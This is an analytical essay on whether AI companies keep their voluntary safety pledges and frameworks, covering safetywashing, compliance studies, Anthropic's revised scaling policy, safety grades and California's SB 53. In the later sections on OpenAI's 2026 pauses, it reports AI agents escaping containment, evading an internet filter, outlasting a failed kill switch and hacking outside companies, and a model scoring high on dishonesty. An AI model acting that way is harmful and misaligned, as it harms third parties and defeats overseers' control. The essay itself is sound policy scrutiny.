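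*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed its title as a word for what companies and researchers do when they exaggerate how much their work helps make AI safe. Scholl compared them to the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. A reader replied that people in AI ethics had already used the word in 2018. *Beware safety-washing* (2023) listed ways an AI company might do it, such as choosing a convenient definition of "safety" or publicising a safety team with little power.

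One reader of that post objected that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could accuse anyone whose approach they dislike of "safety-washing". This is a good reply to complaints about a company's research priorities, but a weaker one to complaints about a broken promise, because the company agreed to that standard itself.

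Researchers also use "safetywashing" for a problem with benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that summarised its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They checked whether more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, the correlation with capability was 79%, higher than the average correlation among the capability tests (67.5%). A company could therefore train a larger model, see its benchmark score rise and advertise the result as progress on safety.

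This second sense doesn't require anyone to break a promise or intend to deceive, but the finding is still a reason not to accept a rising "safety" score as proof that a company has kept a pledge.

### What the companies promised

The White House fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to help outsiders report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

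The July 2023 version of the White House pledge applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had yet released. Read literally, it required nothing of a company whose models stayed slightly behind its rivals'. For the companies that signed that September, the White House changed the pledge to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The Seoul commitments, announced by the British and South Korean governments, are more specific. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not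 keep the risks below the thresholds.

Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". It may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk, and it has to explain how outsiders are involved in its assessments, "if at all". MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the deadline, bringing the total to 20 companies.

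Neither pledge is a hybrid certification regime, because no organization certifies the signatories. The pledges have no auditor or complaints procedure, and nobody can expel a signatory, whereas even the Global Compact expelled companies that stopped reporting.

The companies get credit for their pledges because governments endorse them. The White House called the 2023 promises "a critical step toward developing responsible AI". The UK government's press release in Seoul quoted signatories praising their own commitments, including a co-founder of Inflection AI who called them "a crucial step forward".

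At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four AI developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. When 16 firms made new pledges at the next summit, in Seoul, Computer Weekly had good reason to ask the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough. According to its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and were "a historic first".

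### Scoring the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept their commitments, which the White House had not arranged for anyone to do. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

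A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments are vague.

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
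|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Apple scored lowest, with four, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The overall average was about 53%, though the figure ranges from 52% to 54% across versions of the paper.

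Signing early probably does not explain the first group's lead. The group consists of Inflection and the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. Those six scored highest, averaging 74.4%. Inflection signed on the same day but scored 36.7%, below the second group's average. It had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. The pattern looks like a selection effect, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

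The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero and the average was 17%. The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes average 17%. The second-lowest score was 34.4%, for outside reporting of flaws. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, since a company that pays people to report flaws has good reason to advertise it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

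The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies made no models that produced either and still got all four points. Without those points, the overall average falls only to about 50%. The difference can be larger for a single company, and one that scored 36.7% got four of its eleven points this way.

### Disclosure and conduct

A company scores a point in this study when it publishes a specific claim about what it does. Many of these claims are probably true, because outsiders can test some of them. For example, if a company advertised rewards for reporting flaws and never paid them, researchers would soon complain.

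A zero is harder to interpret because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security scores zero for security if its website doesn't mention it, while a company with mediocre security can score well with a detailed web page. The 17% average therefore doesn't show that most companies left their weights unprotected. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the others could have said more without helping thieves.

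The scores also don't measure how well a company does the things it gets credit for, or whether its other conduct undermines them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The indicators resemble the "strengths" in Berliner and Prakash's study, which rose after companies joined the Global Compact while the "concerns" did not fall. A comparable list of concerns for AI companies might include models released without the promised tests, thefts of model weights and ignored reports of flaws.

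Companies' own accounts of their progress have similar limits. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, asked signatories what they had done. For Amazon, Schrantz (2025) mentioned testing with outside specialists, work with other companies and invisible watermarks in images and video. Google replied to each commitment in turn. As evidence that it had kept its promise to share information about risks, it cited its signing of the Seoul commitments, another unverified promise.

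### Frameworks for the Paris summit

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or not. METR, a non-profit that studies and tests advanced AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had twelve at the end of that year.

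| | Original 16 signatories | Four that joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 10 | 2 (Magic, Nvidia) |
| Related document only | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 0 |
| Neither | 4 (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI) | 2 (01.AI, MiniMax) |

Ten of the original sixteen companies met the deadline, a respectable result for a promise without penalties. But the others seem to have felt little pressure to catch up, since the list of companies that had complied did not grow over the following nine months.

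The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter test and reported that most of the sixteen companies had not fully met the promise. These included Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta and xAI, whose published documents fell short. xAI's, for example, was only a draft at the time. The group said that governments and civil society should stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits" of promises they do not keep, which is very close to the charge that such pledges launder reputations.

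METR's and the Midas Project's counts can both be right, because METR counted documents and the Midas Project judged their contents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks and found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every rival's best practice would score 54%, three times the median.

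### The Gemini 2.5 Pro report

The best-known accusation that a company broke its pledge concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model, which it called its most intelligent yet, on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. In early April Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. By then all users of its free Gemini app had access to the model.

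In mid-April Google published a short model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how its developer tested it. A fuller version came out on 28 April, almost five weeks after the model's release. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside experts had tested the model. But it also confirmed that the institute had received the model only after its release.

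The wording of the pledges helps Google more than its critics might expect. Under the White House pledge, companies have to report publicly on what their systems can do, but the fact sheet sets no deadline. The Seoul text also sets no date for publishing test results. Under it, companies should take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and share confidential details with "trusted actors", including their home government. For Google that is the United States, so the British institute had no clear right to see the model early. A vague reference to outside testers arguably satisfies the duty to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

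Google's use of the word "experimental" is less convincing. Neither the fact sheet nor the Seoul text exempts experimental releases. An exemption might make sense for a small trial, but not for a model that anyone with a free account could use, because the label would not protect those users if the model were dangerous.

Google did not clearly break the letter of either pledge, but it published the report too late to help people decide whether to trust the model in its first weeks. The governments had announced promises about testing and openness, and few people who heard them would have guessed that a safety report could arrive a month after the model. This is a scope gap, and the governments that drafted and promoted the wording share the blame with Google.

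The dispute also partly supports the defenders of pledges. Parliamentarians had a published promise to quote, and Google had to answer them and reveal when the institute had received the model. But the parliamentarians could not take the complaint further, because nobody has the authority to decide whether a signatory has broken the commitments.

### Whether the pledges changed anything

Defenders can point to practices that were unusual a few years ago and are now normal. All 16 White House signatories publish information on what their models can do, and all but Apple say what people should not use them for. Leading developers test their models against misuse before release and let at least some outsiders examine them. A year after the first pledges, an MIT Technology Review assessment cited by Wang and colleagues also found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research.

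It is harder to show that the pledges were the cause. OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it made its White House pledge. Wang and colleagues note that companies have an obvious commercial reason to describe what their models can do. The idea of a safety framework came from METR, and the first company adopted one in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul pledges.

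Three of the sixteen Seoul signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed frameworks when they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had published outlines of their safety policies for the Bletchley summit, as the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records. Of the ten original signatories with frameworks, the other four, Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI, are the most likely to have written theirs because of Seoul.

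The publication dates of the companies' frameworks are the best evidence that the pledge had some effect. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Six companies in three countries are unlikely to have finished at the same time by chance. The pledge almost certainly determined the timing, and some of the smaller developers might not have written a framework without it.

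A company can publish a document to meet a deadline without changing which models it releases. Companies signed the White House pledge on three different dates, which allows a better test. Researchers could use Wang and colleagues' indicators to score company documents from every six months since 2022, including those of leading developers that never signed. If each group's score rose soon after it signed, while the other groups' scores did not, the pledge would be a likely cause. If all the scores rose together, competition or public pressure would be a better explanation. The result would be suggestive at most, because few companies are involved and one of the three groups is Apple alone.

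Internal company records would be more convincing. A dated decision to delay a release, hire a security team or pay for outside tests in order to meet a pledge would show a change in conduct, which a public document cannot do. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, arguing that these reports could help show which actions the companies would not have taken without the pledges.

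Researchers also recommend more precise wording and different commitments for different kinds of company. Some signatories promised to protect model weights even though they hardly develop models. The White House had partly adopted this approach by 2024, when it gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft different duties in a pledge against AI-generated sexual abuse images.

### Where the pledges stand in 2026

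The Biden administration presented the 2023 pledges as a temporary measure. That September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". The companies said they intended to follow the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Biden signed an executive order on AI the next month, so the pledges did not stop the government from acting. This counts against the simplest version of the preemption argument, though the experiments on environmental programmes suggest that pledges could still weaken support for legislation. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 but left the pledges in place. The Biden administration had promised to "remind" companies of their responsibilities, and nobody took over that task after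 it left office.

Some of the companies' promises have since become law. A California act that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. The reporting requirement would have prohibited a delay like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Defenders of the pledges can fairly say that companies had already accepted the idea of publishing such documents, which probably made it easier to legislate. Unlike the pledges, the law sets a deadline and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties.

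The most demanding Seoul commitment, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control, is now in doubt. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to the expert reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Seoul text allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains its reasons in public. The better reading is that a company may change its methods but not abandon the central commitment, although a company could argue that the clause also covers dropping its promise to pause. The text gives neither the British nor the South Korean government any power to enforce the stricter reading.

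## AI companies' own safety rules

Companies that joined the Seoul pledge promised to publish safety frameworks. A framework is more specific than a pledge to a government, and a company that follows one may have to delay a product. But the company writes the framework, decides when it applies and can change it. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which had never led to a pause. Later that year OpenAI twice stopped training advanced models.

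### From threshold to safeguard

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the lower one, "High", OpenAI promises not to release it until the risks have been sufficiently reduced. If a model reaches the higher one, "Critical", OpenAI also has to reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release, because a model that capable could do harm before anyone outside the company had used it.

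OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems. A model also reaches it if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

Staff test the model and compare the results with these definitions. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company has to approve it. Responsible Care worked similarly in its first years, when each chemical company graded itself.

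A company that judges its own compliance can find reasons why a rule does not apply. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher collects examples for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier criticised most of the Seoul signatories.

xAI is the clearest example. In August 2025 the company promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that lied 49% of the time.

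OpenAI's case is harder to judge. In February 2026 it rated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, High for hacking. As Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework, that rating required safeguards against misalignment, or a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. On that reading, the safeguards depended on an ability that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test.

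Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". That same month, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, which is plausible but unproven.

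Outsiders could tell that xAI had broken its own safety rules because it had published a specific number. OpenAI's and Google's rules were vaguer, so people could dispute whether the companies had broken them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central promise, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises it, was that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The last version before the v3.0 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

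Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, splits the old promise into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lists differ most for the most capable systems, such as a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. In its list, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and reports that outsiders review. Anthropic could complete all of these concrete tasks and still be unable to make that argument.

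Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. The first three rows of the table paraphrase the policy, and the last follows from them.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
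| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay as needed until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the one in which people worried about AI would most want somebody to stop, and the one Anthropic thought likely enough to prepare for.

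Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Whether this argument is right depends on how rivals respond. In an invented example, a careful company adds 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and two careless rivals add 2 points each, for a total of 5. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4. But if its customers and researchers move to the rivals, and each rival then adds 2.6 points, the total rises to 5.2. A pause raises the total risk only if the rivals' risk grows by more than the amount the careful company was adding. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of either quantity.

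Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The testers' employer badly wants to avoid a result that would halt its business. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. The pressure is still a serious argument against strict rules that a company enforces on itself, though an outside tester could have reduced it without removing the rule.

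Gallagher accepts much of the diagnosis. On this account, the old policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic, and the solution is requirements that bind every developer. In July 2024, two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient.

The prediction matters for the laundering charge because Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. Its public promise to pause stood for more than two years, and the company withdrew it when a costly pause began to look likely. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it broke no rule. But a promise to pause is worth much less if the company can cancel it before it has to pause, and people who overlooked this gave Anthropic too much credit for the promise.

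Anthropic had also loosened smaller commitments. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. That May it decided that its current security standard did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. It revised the new policy four more times between February and 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

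The rewrite did make Anthropic easier to scrutinise. The company now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models are as bad. If it relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and a separate trust have to approve the report. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms, but Anthropic has to use them only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic also promises that a third party will check roughly once a year whether it followed its own procedures. That check does not cover "substantive outcomes", a limit that also applies to audits of security companies.

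### Grades from a campaign group

The AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Axios reported. They relied mainly on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The institute also sent each company a survey, which five completed. The table gives some of the index's results. "Existential safety" concerns preventing disasters that could threaten humanity as a whole.

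| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or removing their commitments to pause, and said this had undermined frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's overall grade did not change when it dropped its commitment, and its framework still received the highest mark. Both judgments can be right, because the ranking compares companies with one another. But a customer who looks only at the ranking would not learn that Anthropic had removed its most demanding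 promise.

The grades also depend on how much a company publishes. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the four companies that ignored the survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) finished in the bottom four places. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, since its customers can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for controls on use, but it does not explain why a company would get an F for its framework, or lack of one.

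The institute's views probably influence the existential safety grades most. The panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have long warned about advanced AI, and a more optimistic panel might have given higher grades. Readers can check the finding about pauses by comparing the old and new policies. Anthropic's policies confirm it. In OpenAI's case, "weakened" does not mean "removed", because the April 2025 framework still requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model, and OpenAI applied that rule a month after the Index appeared.

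The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* describes a similar retreat on military work by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

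More than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories have a competing interest, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The Future of Life Institute's chair and president, Krueger from the Index's panel and the head of the Midas Project also signed, so the Index, the watchdog's reports and the statement are not three independent verdicts.

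The signatories single out Anthropic, even though it has the best grade, because they say only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation commercially. This fits the idea of unearned credit, since a company that deserves a C+ but is trusted as if it had earned an A has more of it than one that deserves an F and that everybody distrusts.

The accusation about weakened pledges is correct, but the statement's word "quietly" is unfair. Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy on its website the day it took effect and explained its reasons.

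The lobbying charge has weaker support. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's claim that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. But Anthropic endorsed California's law on frontier AI. In October 2026 somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals in legislative form, and that the draft left out some things the company would like in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, and that the terms were bad.

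The charge of racing is a disagreement about strategy as much as about honesty. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in June 2026 Anthropic warned about self-improving models and called for a global pause. A company can consistently ask everyone to stop and refuse to stop alone if it believes that a careful leader makes the race safer. Anyone who doubts that belief will see a company that profits from the danger it describes. The Center adds that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, which makes the doubt more reasonable.

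An Anthropic spokesperson replied, in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially. The quoted reply doesn't mention the promise to pause. If competitors copy a leader's safeguards, this argument is a version of the baseline defence, and the spread of safety frameworks since 2023 gives it some support. But by July 2026 the four highest-ranked companies had all weakened their promises to pause, so competitors can also converge on a lower standard.

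It is hard to say how much Anthropic gains from its reputation. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community because of its founding mission, which is good evidence that its reputation helped it hire. On the morning of the share sale, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq that the company's "safety-first" culture set it apart. Yet its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", giving them a blunter account of the danger than most buyers of certified goods get. Nobody has measured how much of the share price, if any, comes from a belief that Anthropic is safer than its rivals.

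### OpenAI stops its own training

Firms that want only a reputation for safety would avoid any safeguard that places a heavy burden on them. OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is therefore the best evidence against the view that AI companies' safety rules are only publicity. It is still unclear how much of that conduct the rules caused.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume one by one as it secured them.

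On 7 August OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever Astra could act as an agent.

This case comes closest to a framework working as its designers intended. Astra approached a threshold that OpenAI had published in advance, and the company applied the safeguards required at that threshold. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the incident alone would not explain OpenAI's special restrictions on it. But the wider slowdown had already started. Axios reports that, earlier the same week, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

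On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face incident, the Astra results and rapid progress in its research as reasons. It said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its current framework, so the framework cannot have required everything the company did.

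OpenAI described "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. But the delay to Astra was short, since OpenAI had released the model by 11 September. The pauses may also have burdened OpenAI less than they seem to. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that computing power was so scarce that September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Less training could have freed some computing power for existing customers, although OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the pauses.

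Outside pressure was growing too. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress had demanded urgent action over the Hugging Face attack. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention and calls from AI companies' chief executives for a slowdown. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies.

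None of this stopped training at once. The second pause began on 20 September, after another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model found a gap in the filter meant to block its internet access, and that a kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The order of events suggests that the escape was the immediate cause of the pause, though a company under less scrutiny might have resumed sooner.

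| OpenAI's action in 2026 | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping some research jobs after the July attack | Incident |
| Restricting work on Astra from 7 August | Framework, soon after an incident |
| Pausing some training for two weeks, announced on 18 August | Incident and the Astra results |
| Pausing training and evaluation from 20 September to 1 October | Second incident |
| New rules on training, published in September and November | Both incidents |

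A pledge was therefore the main cause of one of these five actions and contributed to another. Nobody has shown that the White House pledge did as much. The pauses are also relevant to Anthropic's argument about stopping alone. OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals and still released its new model within weeks. This shows that a leading company can withstand a short pause, but it is little evidence about the open-ended pause that Anthropic feared.

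OpenAI then turned some of what it had learned into standing rules. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star". By November, its frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. An auditor could check the 35-second limit by timing it, but judging a safety case takes expertise and access to the company's evidence, and OpenAI still judges its own safety cases.

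The companies have also published accounts of their own models' misconduct. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack and the September escape, and in the summer it emerged that Anthropic's agents had hacked outside companies. An attack on another company would be hard to keep secret, so the September report, which disclosed a failure inside the laboratory, is stronger evidence of candour. Such disclosures do the opposite of reputation laundering, at least in the short term, because they give critics facts that make a company look worse. Ranking companies by how many incidents they report would punish the honest ones, as ITSCI complains about its rivals.

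### From promise to law

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that such pledges provide a basis for later legislation. This is largely true of safety frameworks. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Both state laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on companies that sign it.

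The table shows what became of the main promises under the California law, which took effect in January 2026.

| Promise | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required |
| Follow the published framework | Required, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Report on a new frontier model by the time of its release | Required |
| Set thresholds and safeguards at a particular level | The company chooses |
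| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Binding only if the company's legal framework includes it |
| Let an independent body verify compliance | Not required |

The law can therefore hold a company to its commitments, but the company still decides what they are, which gives it a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached. Anthropic confirms the separation in the 2026 policy, saying that it wanted to keep that policy focused on its most important measures and would meet legal requirements through other documents.

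This creates a scope gap, because someone who hears that California requires Anthropic to follow its safety framework will probably think of the famous policy, when the law applies to the lesser-known one. Anthropic can earn its reputation from the famous policy, which is detailed, while limiting its legal risk because the document the law covers is vague. In Anthropic's defence, lawyers would advise any company against making every ambition a legal duty, and a law that did so might lead companies to stop publishing ambitious policies.

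Enforcement is so far the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Google updated Deep Think after the California law took effect, so both disputes would have been natural first cases. Gallagher reports no penalty over either, and mentions no enforcement under the EU code. The possible fines are also small. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would earn the maximum fine for one violation in less than half an hour. A public finding that a company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine.

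Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to write good technical rules, which is a respectable reason to leave the standards to companies. Gallagher partly agrees, and points to accounting as a model. An expert non-profit writes American accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies don't write the rules that their auditors apply. Anthropic's policy recommends a similar arrangement, in which third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic and its critics disagree about what the company should do until such a body exists.

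In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. It did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. If Congress overrode the state laws, frameworks would become voluntary again in California and New York, and American companies could abandon them unless the EU's rules still applied.
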